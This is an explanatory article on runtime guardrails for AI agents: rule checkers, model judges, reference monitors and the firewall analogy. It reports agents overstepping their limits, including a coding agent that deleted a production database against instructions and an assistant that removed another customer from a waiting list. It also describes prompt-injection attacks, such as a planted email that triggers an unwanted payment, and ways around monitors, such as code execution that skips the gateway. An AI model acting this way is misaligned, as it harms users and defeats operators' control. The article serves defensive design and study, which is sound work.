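# Runtime guardrails for AI agents: what rule-based checking can know about an agent's purpose

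## What is a runtime guardrail, and what is it asked to check?

A runtime guardrail checks an AI agent's proposed action before the action takes effect. Companies install guardrails because they have begun to let agents issue refunds, change bookings, edit databases and send email without a person approving every step. The word "guardrail" covers several mechanisms that have little in common, and they differ most in how far they take account of what the user wanted.

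### Agents, tools, operators and users

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and on its own it can only produce text. A tool is a software function that does something like read an email, search a database or make a bank transfer. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the function and gives its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the function and returns the result to the model. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google researchers, describes this process as a loop. At each turn, the model receives the task and all previous calls and results, then produces either the next call or a signal that the task is complete.

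Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside software. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes how a tool call works. The agent's software connects to a tool server and receives a list of tools with descriptions and parameters. The model picks a tool based on its description and constructs the arguments. The software then sends the request, and the server executes it. The protocol has no built-in step for deciding whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments. A runtime guardrail on tool calls adds that step.

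An agent acts for two parties, an operator and a user. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its rules, such as a bank or an airline (laws often call it the deployer). The user is the person whose request the agent carries out. Sometimes the operator and user are the same person, as when somebody installs an open-source assistant on a laptop. More often, the operator writes the rules months before a user makes a request, without knowing what that request will be.

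### One payment, two purposes

Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that can read its user's inbox and bank records and has a tool called send_money. The user asks it to refund the person who sent money last week, so the assistant looks up the transaction and correctly calls send_money. On another day, the same user asks only for a summary of the inbox. One of the emails contains an instruction to pay somebody, and the payment is theft when the assistant follows that instruction and calls send_money again.

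Both cases use the same tool, and the recipient and amount could be the same too. The difference is the purpose, meaning the end that the action serves. As Tiffany and colleagues point out, a rule fixed in advance must either permit send_money, which allows theft during the inbox summary, or forbid it, which blocks the refund. A $100 cap or a list of approved payees would reduce the possible loss but would not distinguish the two payments.

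Tiffany and colleagues accept that rules written in advance suit single-purpose agents, since a developer who knows what a program is for can list what it should do. The only purpose anyone can know in advance for a general assistant is to do what its user asks, which is too broad to produce a useful list.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Even if operators try to make the model itself behave, they also want a separate safeguard, because models make mistakes and outsiders can misdirect them.

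Agents can make these mistakes without an attacker being involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a press report about a gym-booking system. According to ASD (2026), an AI assistant had booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant achieved what the user had asked for, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and it could not undo what it had done. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" result, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

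In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors systematically. They ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, and wrote the enforceable part of each company's policy as formal rules. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that broke those rules and changed the state of the system, in 28 conversations. The largest model also reviewed the transcripts and flagged 9.7% of the unguarded conversations as breaking the policy. That figure is approximate because the model was also grading its own conversations. All five models are small by current standards, and the two smallest had the highest rates. The leading commercial models may well do better, but an operator that moves money would need the rate to be close to zero.

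In a prompt injection attack, someone deliberately places text in material that an agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email containing instructions meant to make an agent that monitors email download malware. The attack works because language models do not reliably separate commands from data. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, explains that both arrive as tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

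More capable models can be more vulnerable to indirect injection, in which the hostile text arrives through a tool's output. Sankar and colleagues also tested their five models against this kind of attack. It succeeded 3.1% of the time against the smallest model, 37.0% against the second largest, and 28.3% against the largest, which came from a later release. The smallest model's rate is plausibly low because very weak models often fail at the attacker's task, just as they fail at the user's.

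AWS therefore concludes that an operator should treat the model as an untrusted component. The model's plan is in doubt, so the model cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits. It can affect the outside world only through tool calls, so the natural place for a check is between the model and its tools.

### Four things that people call guardrails

The weakest of the four is an instruction in the prompt. The operator writes "never share personal data" or "do not change the production database" into the text that the model receives at the start. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to make no changes. In an internal Microsoft test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, the violation rate was 26.67% when safety instructions in the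 prompt were the only protection. The test was small and Microsoft has a product to promote, though the result agrees with the general finding that models often, but not always, follow instructions. Baracaldo accepts such instructions as guidance but objects to counting them as enforcement. They are not runtime guardrails by the definition at the head of this section, because nothing checks the action.

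A text filter checks a model's input or output. Some filters match simple patterns, such as the format of a US Social Security number, while others are trained classifiers that look for hate speech or the typical wording of an attack. In the send_money example, a filter might catch the planted email before the assistant acts on it. If it misses the email, it can do little to stop the payment, because a payment order contains no offensive words or leaked secrets. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, makes the same distinction for Microsoft's products, where content filters handle the model's input and output and a separate toolkit governs its actions.

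A model judge is a language model that assesses whether a proposed action is acceptable. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes one such service. For each proposed tool call, a language model receives the call, the user's prompt, the conversation so far and the operator's constraints in plain English, and returns a verdict of allow or deny. If the user asked for a summary of the calendar and the agent proposes to send an email, the service is meant to deny the call. In principle, then, a model judge can distinguish the refund from the theft. But its verdict is an interpretation, which can vary and can be wrong, and Tiffany and colleagues warn that a judge that reads untrusted text may itself be manipulated by an injection.

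A rule checker evaluates explicit rules in code, without using a model. It compares the tool's name, the arguments and certain recorded facts with the operator's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The same call and the same facts always produce the same decision. Because the checker does not interpret prose, the wording of an email cannot change how it applies the rules, but it also cannot infer the user's intent from the conversation.

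Baracaldo sensibly suggests choosing among these by how concrete the policy is. She recommends deterministic enforcement for concrete policies, such as "remove Social Security numbers". Other policies are inherently fuzzy. Nobody has a deterministic test for whether a chatbot is flattering its user, for example, so a statistical method is the best available. She warns against using a statistical method where a deterministic one exists.

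Products mix these categories. Strands Agents, an agent framework, describes an add-on called Agent Control under runtime guardrails. Agent Control offers pattern matching, lists and format checks alongside evaluation by an AI model, and applies them to both the agent's text and its tool calls. So a buyer can learn very little from the word "guardrails" about how a product reaches a decision.

### Rule checkers in use

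AWS made its rule checker, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It sits in a gateway, which relays an agent's calls to remote tools. Once the operator attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits (default deny). One of AWS's sample rules allows a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, excluding limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login credential that the model cannot alter, while the quantity and product types come from the model's own call, and the rule does not check why the customer wants the items.

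A language model can still help write the rules before they take effect. AWS's product documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, says an operator can describe a rule in English and have a language model draft the formal version. Automated checks then look for drafts that permit too much, permit too little or contain conditions that can never be met. The documentation also describes rules that use an outside signal, such as a score for how likely a prompt attack is, so even this product can combine fixed rules with a statistical estimate if the operator chooses.

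Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that was in public preview in April 2026, does a similar job. It evaluates each call against written rules and allows it, denies it or requires approval. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit governs agents' actions but not their reasoning. If the rules permit both reading a database and posting to a chat channel, an agent could read the customer list and post it publicly, because each step is permitted.

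A guardrail's placement matters as much as its rules. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can affect the world, and a gateway covers only some of them. An agent that can run its own code, for example, may open a network connection directly, bypassing the gateway's checks.

### Three claims about rule checking

The case for rule checkers rests on three claims. One is that a checker can verify a request against the operator's rules without knowing the goal behind it. This is clearly true in a narrow sense, as the discount rule shows. Sankar and colleagues prove mathematically that their checker admits only calls that satisfy its written policy, but they note that the guarantee is relative to that policy and does not cover the model's reasoning. The dispute is over how much such verification is worth. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, argues that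 some harmful actions look identical to harmless ones, so any rule strict enough to stop the harmful actions must also stop the harmless ones. The two send_money payments are an example. An operator can tolerate such pairs if they are rare, but if they are common, it must choose between allowing harmful actions and refusing legitimate work.

A rule checker therefore seems to resemble a network firewall, which passes or drops traffic according to set rules without needing to understand what the traffic is for. The comparison appeals to companies that already run firewalls, but *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking agents' tool calls, among other things, that also has layers to interpret meaning and track the conversation. The paper argues that conventional firewalls can do neither.

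The remaining claim is that whoever wrote the rules is responsible for their gaps, meaning situations where the rules are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. If the checker followed its rules and harm still resulted, the fault would seem to lie with whoever wrote them, normally the operator. Vendors have reason to agree. Siddique's article ends with a legal disclaimer that Microsoft's sample policies are illustrations unfit for production use and that customers should consult their own lawyers. But it isn't always clear who wrote a rule. An operator may type one sentence of English, a vendor's model may turn it into a formal rule, and the rule may omit a case that the sentence was meant to cover.

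## How does a rule checker decide whether to allow an action?

A rule checker intercepts every tool call, collects facts about it, evaluates the operator's rules on those facts and returns a verdict, usually with a reason that the agent can use to plan its next step. LeanGuard, which Sankar and colleagues built, is a convenient example because they published its decision rule as a formula and proved that the code implements it. They wrote LeanGuard in Lean 4, a programming language that also lets a computer check mathematical proofs.

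### From proposed call to verdict

Under LeanGuard, the agent writes its tool calls as usual, and the host program (the harness) holds each one as a proposal until the check is over. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the same division between a model that proposes and a host that authorises, for agents that run on a user's own machine, but offers no proof.

The checker then needs facts, which come from three sources. The call contains the tool's name and arguments. A component called the adapter takes a snapshot of the relevant part of the operator's database and uses it to work out any facts the rules mention, such as who owns an order. The host also keeps a journal of earlier calls and their outcomes. Together, these are the visible facts. The agent cannot edit the snapshot or the journal.

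The checker does not treat the agent's claims about the situation as facts. Suppose someone has planted a sentence in a product note saying that the customer has already approved an exchange. An agent that relies on the note will repeat the claim. If the checker accepted it, the injection would get past the checker too, and the checker would add very little protection. The checker in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) follows much the same principle, taking facts only from real tool results and the user's messages.

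The model writes a tool call's arguments, but the checker can still rely on those that determine what the tool does. If the agent asks to refund $40, the tool will refund $40. An argument such as "customer_approved: true" is less reliable, because the model can write it even if the customer hasn't approved.

LeanGuard either allows or denies a tool call. If it allows the call, the host notes in the journal that it is about to run the tool, runs it, and later records whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. If it denies the call, the agent can receive the names of the rules that failed and a hint in plain English, such as an instruction to ask the customer for confirmation, and then plans again. The hint seems useful, since agents that got a bare refusal often retried the same call. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 when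 refusals came with an explanation.

### Permits, requirements and prohibitions

LeanGuard's rules come in three kinds. A permit places an action in a class that the operator has authorised. A requirement is a condition that must hold whenever it applies. A prohibition blocks an action outright. Write *c* for the context of a decision, which consists of the proposed call, the facts from the operator's records and the history. Let *p*, *r* and *f* stand for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to *c*. The decision rule is then:

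allow(*c*) ⇔ (*p*₁(*c*) ∨ *p*₂(*c*) ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁(*c*) ∧ *r*₂(*c*) ∧ …) ∧ (¬*f*₁(*c*) ∧ ¬*f*₂(*c*) ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*)

The checker allows a call if and only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and no rule fails to evaluate.

If no permit applies, the first bracket is an "or" with nothing in it, which is false, so the call fails. This is how LeanGuard implements default deny. A permitted call with no relevant requirements passes the second bracket, because an "and" with nothing in it is true. Because "and" joins the four parts, a permit can never cancel a requirement, so an operator can safely write a broad permit, such as "the agent may modify orders", and narrow it afterwards.

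Whether to write a rule as a requirement or a prohibition is partly a matter of taste. "Never refund more than the customer paid" and "a refund must not exceed what the customer paid" block the same calls. Sankar and colleagues expressed every ban as a requirement in their policies for retail, airline and telecom agents. Those three policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools and take up 583 lines.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, makes different choices for coding agents that type commands into a terminal. A Tether rule names a type of action, tests a condition and returns allow or deny, or returns nothing if the action is of another type. A single denial overrides any number of approvals. If no rule matches, the checker applies a default set by the policy's author. The policy tested in the paper allows actions by default, presumably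 because a coding agent runs too many harmless commands for anyone to list. With this default, the policy's author has to think of each harmful action beforehand.

Tether policies can also build on one another. If a policy *requires* a second policy, both must allow the action. If it *grants* a second policy, the second policy's approval counts only when no rule in the first matches the action. A company could write one policy on protected files and have every team's policy require it, so that no team could loosen it by accident.

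### Rules over history

Many rules depend on earlier events as well as the present state. For example, a shop may want its agent to read an order before changing it, or to exchange an order only once. LeanGuard has three operators for such rules. PREVIOUS means that something was true at the preceding relevant event. ONCE means that a matching event happened earlier. SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event, for example, that a customer has stayed logged in since passing an identity check.

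The rule's author can limit each operator to a period of time, and to events that concern the same customer, conversation or record. Without the second limit, an agent could satisfy "read the order before changing it" by reading another customer's order.

Confirmations need more care because a customer agrees to a specific action. LeanGuard's host builds a proposal containing the exact action, its arguments, the details on the customer's screen and a digest of the database state on which the decision depends. A confirmation counts only if it matches all of these, nobody has revoked it and no earlier call has used it. For example, a customer's yes to a $40 refund cannot authorise a $400 refund or a second $40 refund.

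The digest deals with outdated approvals. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of a woman renewing her passport with an agent's help. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The record remains in the agent's context and is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one. Under a scheme like LeanGuard's, the edit would change the digest, assuming the digest covers the draft, so an earlier confirmation would no longer match.

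A rule that allows an action only once is also hard to enforce when software fails. A payment provider may time out, leaving the host unsure whether the money was sent. LeanGuard treats a single-use action as used as soon as the host records that it is sending the call. If the outcome is unknown, the action still counts as used, and the host does not retry it automatically. A customer may have to wait while someone sorts out a missing refund, but the agent will not pay the refund twice.

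Tether tracks history differently, by attaching labels to files. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, a company lets its agent upload status reports to an outside site but wants its server inventory to stay private. The agent uploads a report, and Tether allows it because the report is labeled Public. The agent then copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to Sensitive. When the agent runs exactly the same upload command again, Tether denies it. Each copy gets the label of its source, so a single rule also blocks the upload if the agent first moves the inventory through five temporary files.

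The text of a command is a poor guide to what it does, so Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network request, and records the program's calls to the operating system. If the policy permits everything that happened, Tether applies the changes. Otherwise it discards them. The records do not show exactly which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if none did.

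### When a fact is missing

When a checker cannot complete a check, it fails open if it lets the call through and fails closed if it blocks the call. A checker can fail open without anyone having chosen that behavior. For example, suppose a refund requires that "the account has no fraud flag", and the request arrives while the fraud database is down. Because the rule requires the absence of a flag, a carelessly written checker treats the failed lookup as meeting the requirement and approves the refund.

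The last term in LeanGuard's formula is meant to prevent this. LeanGuard distinguishes a condition that is false from one that it could not evaluate, and denies the call if any relevant part of the policy returned an error. This also applies to rules containing "or". If the rule is "a manager approved, or the account has no fraud flag", a failure in the fraud database does not count as having no fraud flag.

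Alglave and Cousot show the general principle that a sound guard may accept an action only if it would be acceptable in every state of the world that fits what the guard has observed. For example, if a refund is correct only when the parcel has come back, a checker that cannot detect returns must refuse refunds even to customers who did return their parcels.

So failing closed has drawbacks, some of them unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped in the customer-service tests, 72 failed because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices. An operator might reasonably fail open for looking up opening hours, but this would be a bad idea for payments, because an attacker could then get around the fraud rule by taking down the fraud database.

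Failing closed is a separate setting from default deny. The default applies to calls that no rule mentions, while failing open or closed determines what happens when a rule applies but cannot be evaluated. A policy could allow unlisted actions by default and still fail closed. The preference for refusal in both cases is old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes "fail-safe defaults" among its design principles.

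### Three refunds

Here is an invented example in LeanGuard's style. An online shop gives its customer-service agent a refund tool and writes four rules:

- **Permit:** the agent may refund an order that belongs to the logged-in customer.
- **Requirement:** all refunds on an order, including the proposed one, must not exceed what the customer paid.
- **Requirement:** a refund of more than $100 needs an unused confirmation from a member of staff for that exact refund.
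- **Prohibition:** no refund may go to a card other than the one that paid.

A customer has paid $180 for an order, and the shop has refunded nothing so far. The agent proposes three refunds in turn, all to the original card.

| Rule | Refund of $40 | Refund of $150 | Refund of $140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer owns the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total within $180 | Yes: $0 + $40 = $40 | No: $40 + $150 = $190 | Yes: $40 + $140 = $180 |
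| Staff confirmation | Not needed | Missing | Missing |
| Different card | No | No | No |
| Verdict | Allowed | Blocked | Sent for confirmation |

The $150 refund breaks two rules because it lacks confirmation and would take the total over $180. Confirmation would fix only the first problem, so the reason returned to the agent should mention the limit, and ideally the $140 that remains. The agent then proposes $140. Now only the confirmation is missing, so the host shows a member of staff the order, the amount and the card. LeanGuard still classes this verdict as a denial, with a hint about how to fix it. Other products, including Microsoft's toolkit, have a separate "requires approval" verdict. Once the staff member agrees, the agent repeats the call and the checker allows it.

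If the payment provider had timed out during the first refund, the $40 would still count towards the total, and $140 would still be the largest possible refund.

None of the four rules tests the reason for the refund, so the checker treats an honest refund and one prompted by an injected instruction the same way, as it does the two send_money payments. If the shop's records include fault reports, the shop could also require that the customer reported a fault, and the checker would then verify that the report exists.

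### The reference monitor

The design is much older than AI agents. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force considered computers that people with different security clearances would share. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write a program to subvert it from within. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a remedy called the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

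Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be impossible to tamper with, and the system must invoke it every time. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing it meets the other two conditions.

He used a Honeywell computer of the time to show how demanding these conditions are. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, much like a reference monitor, but a program had to call on the operating system to read or write files. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to analyse.

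Like Anderson's malicious user, an agent that reads hostile email holds a legitimate account, but its next action may serve someone else. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that puts a reference monitor where the agent calls its tools. Besides the users and files in Anderson's list, FORGE's rules can refer to the model call that produced a message, the exchange between agents that led to an action, and the approvals behind that action.

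Complete mediation, the condition that the check must always run, is probably the hardest to meet in an agent system, because an agent can affect the world in many ways without passing through a gateway. LeanGuard's policy is 583 lines, which is small compared with Honeywell's operating system, but the adapter and the host also have to be correct. Tether depends on much more, including the host's operating-system kernel, the network proxy and the software that traces commands.

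Anderson also noted that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified every user and that other measures protect the equipment and the communication lines. If a thief logs in to the shop with a customer's stolen password, the checker still finds that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Checkers of this type cannot enforce some rules, however well the rules are written. Schneider worked out which ones in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy, such as reference monitors and firewalls. These mechanisms can base a decision on what has happened so far and what the program is about to do, but not on what will happen later or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

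Three constraints follow. The monitor must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs. It must stop a run that currently violates the policy, even if later steps might correct the violation, because the run could end at any moment. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all three constraints is a safety property, which requires that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo it. Schneider's theorem is that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties.

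"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. A monitor can enforce it with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", by blocking any message in the second state. "A customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because the seller might still deliver however long the customer has waited. A monitor can approximate it by blocking everything except delivery after the seller takes payment. But the seller can still do nothing, and the monitor cannot force it to deliver.

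Schneider also excluded policies on information flow. An output reveals a secret if the output would have been different had the secret been different, which depends on runs other than the one being monitored. Tether's labels are a substitute that a monitor can enforce, but Sistla and colleagues accept that the labels cannot guarantee an information-flow policy exactly.

The converse of the theorem is false, because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. For example, "nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

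Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extended the result to agents' tool calls. Ray asks when a checker can stop every violation without interfering with any compliant run. A checker that must decide before each irreversible action can do this only if the policy is a safety property and the checker can tell from the history whether the run is still acceptable. Daily spending caps meet these conditions, as does the rule "send nothing after the user withdraws access". The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not. If the checker allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to send the confirmation. A different kind of monitor, which can hold the payment and release it together with the confirmation, could enforce this rule.

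Operators can often get most of what they want by rewording a rule as a safety property. For example, "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment.

Schneider's monitor ends the program, whereas an agent's checker refuses one call and lets the agent try something else. This makes little difference to the theory, because Schneider found that letting a monitor notify the program instead of ending it does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

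Ray's result also assumes that the checker can correctly determine whether each rule's conditions are met. Checking a cap takes only addition, but enforcing "Never email personal data to an unapproved address" requires a way to recognise personal data, which in practice will be a classifier that makes mistakes.

### What the proofs guarantee

Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard is sound for every policy and every context, meaning that it allows only calls that satisfy the written policy. The proof compares the program that evaluates the rules with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean, written in a standard logic of events over time. It shows that the two agree on every possible history, including when a fact is missing. Lean checks the proof when the operator builds the policy, so the check adds no work to individual calls.

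The theorem therefore rules out bugs in the evaluator, such as a ONCE operator that skips the oldest event in the journal. Concluding that the agent cannot do what the policy forbids requires three further assumptions.

The facts given to a rule checker must be accurate. If the adapter attributes an order to the wrong customer, LeanGuard will correctly apply its rules to false information. Consent is a particular weakness because the proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record that the customer agreed. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found that some of its confirmations were incorrect. Tether similarly depends on its tracing software. When Sistla and colleagues tested an early version against an adversarial agent, they discovered that the tracer missed hard links, which give one file a second name. This let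 attacks through even though the proofs about Tether's rules still held.

Mediation must be complete, for Anderson's reasons. The theorem concerns calls that reach the checker.

The rule set must also be correct, and proofs can help to some extent. Sistla and colleagues proved that, for any policy written in Tether's rule language, adding a permissive rule never overturns an existing denial, nothing can bypass a required policy, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves labels and privileges unchanged. These properties prevent some well-known surprises for policy writers, such as an early rule hiding a later one in a firewall-style list.

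They also proved seven statements about the particular policy they tested. One is that no permitted run, however long, brings data labeled Secret into the agent's context. A policy author states an outcome to avoid, and a language model tries to write either a proof that the policy prevents it or a sequence of actions that causes it. Lean checks the proof and rejects it if it is wrong. The policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, so this is a much better test than reading it through. A person still has to choose which outcomes to rule out and label the secret files.

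Proofs of this kind do not detect rules that block too much. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn a written policy into rules. The sentence "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get started. The rule set was still safe in Schneider's sense, because blocking more behaviour never violates a safety property.

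## How far does the comparison with a network firewall hold?

Companies often describe a rule checker as a firewall for agents. A network firewall sits between two networks, usually a company's own and the internet, and controls which traffic may pass. *Behavior of and Requirements for Internet Firewalls* (RFC 2979; Freed, 2000), a memo to internet engineers, defines a firewall as something that screens traffic and blocks whatever it classes as inappropriate or dangerous.

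The comparison is reassuring because firewalls have protected companies for decades without any information about what their users were trying to achieve. But each generation of firewalls has examined more of the traffic than the one before, because the clues that earlier ones used stopped being reliable.

### From addresses to content

Computers send data across a network in small chunks called packets. Each packet has a header with the sender's address, the destination address and usually a port number, which the receiving computer uses to pass the data to the right program. By convention, web servers use port 80 and mail servers use port 25.

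The first firewalls, which engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation described in 1987, were packet filters. According to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a packet filter reads each packet's source and destination addresses, its protocol, its direction of travel, and sometimes its ports. It ignores the packet's contents and checks each packet separately. For example, an administrator might write a rule that lets outsiders reach port 25 on the mail server and nothing else.

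Such a filter has no information about purpose. It uses the port as a rough guide to the application, and it treats an invoice and a phishing email alike because both are mail. This was good enough for a lot of security work, since administrators mostly wanted to block outsiders from services that no outsider had a reason to use.

A packet filter also relies on the header being accurate, but an attacker can forge the sender's address or mark a packet as part of a conversation that never took place. Stateful firewalls deal with this by keeping a table of conversations. When an office computer contacts a website, the firewall checks its rules, then records both addresses, both ports and the state "initiated". Once the two computers complete their opening exchange, the entry changes to "established" and later packets that match it can pass. The firewall can then drop a packet marked as part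 of a conversation that isn't in the table.

The table gives a little evidence of what people want, because if a computer inside the company started the conversation, somebody inside presumably wanted the reply. *On Firewalls in Network Security* (Gont and Baker, 2016), an expired draft for internet engineers, states the underlying assumption that equipment inside the perimeter is under local control and so is "probably doing reasonable things". That assumption fails for an agent that has just read a malicious email, even though the agent is inside the perimeter.

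Application firewalls read the contents as well. NIST's examples are blocking an email with an executable attachment, blocking the command that uploads a file while allowing downloads, and noticing a command that arrives without the earlier command it depends on. A related design, the application-proxy gateway, accepts the sender's connection, inspects the request and opens a second connection to the destination. It needs a separate program for each kind of traffic. Vendors also offered generic proxies for unfamiliar applications, but these simply let the traffic through, which lost most of the design's benefit.

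Administrators wanted this extra information partly because attacks had moved into the content, and partly because firewalls had changed how people wrote software. Default deny blocked new applications, so developers disguised them as web traffic, which almost every firewall allowed. Freed had advised against using port 80 just because it was likely to be open. By 2016, according to Gont and Baker, the practice had broken the assumption that a port number identifies an application. Next-generation firewalls therefore identify the application from the data itself, whatever port it uses. Many also identify the individual user and look for signatures of known attacks.

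Even these firewalls identify operations, not purposes. A firewall may detect that a particular employee is uploading files to a file-sharing site, but the upload looks much the same whether the files are for a client or for the employee's next employer.

Reading more of the traffic has drawbacks too. Gont and Baker warn that the higher the level at which a firewall enforces a policy, the more information it has to store and the more ways an attacker has to disguise the traffic. Encryption can hide the contents completely unless the firewall can decrypt them.

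By these standards, the counterpart of a packet filter would be a list of permitted tool names, and LeanGuard belongs with the later firewalls. Its journal of earlier calls serves the same purpose as a stateful firewall's table, and its adapter encodes knowledge of one business, as a proxy encodes knowledge of one kind of traffic. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, goes further by tracing what led to a proposed action, because the call and a fixed view of its context don't always contain enough information to decide whether to allow it.

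### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked where designers should put functions such as error checking. They argued that some functions depend on information available only to the applications at the two ends. The network between them cannot complete such a function, though it can sometimes provide a partial version that improves performance.

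Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk and sends it across the network in packets. B puts the file back together and writes it to its own disk. Even if the network guarantees perfect delivery, a faulty disk or a software bug on either computer can damage the file. To catch such damage, the program has to read the finished copy back from B's disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, it tries again. Once the program does this, the network's guarantee saves some retries but adds nothing to correctness.

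Saltzer and colleagues also describe a real failure at MIT. A network there used a checksum to protect data on each hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But the data was unprotected while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to find and fix the errors by comparing the files with old printed listings.

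Doing what the user asked is an end-to-end function for an agent. The user knows what the request meant, and may find out only later whether the agent fulfilled it. A checker between the agent and its tools can confirm that a refund is within the limit, but it cannot confirm that it is the refund the customer wanted.

Two smaller examples from the same paper also apply well to rule checkers. A network can confirm that a message arrived, but the sender usually wants to know whether the program at the other end acted on it. Similarly, a log entry showing that an agent's call was permitted and ran successfully is weak evidence that the task is done. A network can also discard duplicate packets, but it cannot recognize an impatient user's second login request as a duplicate. A rule checker can stop an agent from sending one refund twice, but it cannot determine whether two hotel bookings for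 the same night are a mistake or are meant for a family that needs both.

Operators should probably worry most about repeating what happened at MIT, where the check on each hop worked as designed but programmers relied on it and left out the check that mattered. An operator who installs a rule checker and then stops sending customers confirmation emails or reviewing a sample of completed tasks would make the same mistake.

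The middle can still be useful. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and one exception they make closely fits agents. Applications should encrypt their own messages, because only they can manage the keys and confirm who sent what. But a network might also encrypt everything that enters it, in case a misbehaving user or program tries to leak information. The paper calls this "one more firewall". The two kinds of encryption meet different requirements, so neither can replace the other. A rule checker similarly prevents certain harms whatever the agent is trying to do.

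In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors turns this exception into a general test of who is responsible for the function and whether they can trust the endpoints. For example, armed forces want to use commercial computers without having to prove that the computers keep secrets, so they encrypt the links between them. An operator who distrusts a language model has the same reason to put a check outside it.

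What counts as an end also matters. Moors notes that the end is usually the uppermost entity in the system, such as a human user. By that definition the agent's model is an intermediary, because it sits between the user and the tool, so asking the model to review its own work would not complete the function either.

Gont and Baker argue that firewalls can interfere with traffic without violating the end-to-end argument, as some engineers complain they do, provided that the policy is consistent and easy to explain. They object to intermittent or unpredictable behaviour because the people affected cannot work out what went wrong. A rule checker does well by this standard, and a model judge does worse because its verdicts can vary.

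### Likenesses and differences

| | Network firewall | Rule checker for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Between two networks | Between an agent and its tools |
| Author of the rules | Network administrator | Operator |
| Anything that no rule mentions | Usually blocked | Usually blocked |
| Needs to know the goal | No | No |
| Information it uses | Addresses, ports, earlier traffic, sometimes content | Tool name, arguments, business records, earlier calls |
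| Meaning of what it reads | Mostly fixed by technical standards | Often open-ended |
| Result of letting something through | A program receives data | A tool acts, often at once |

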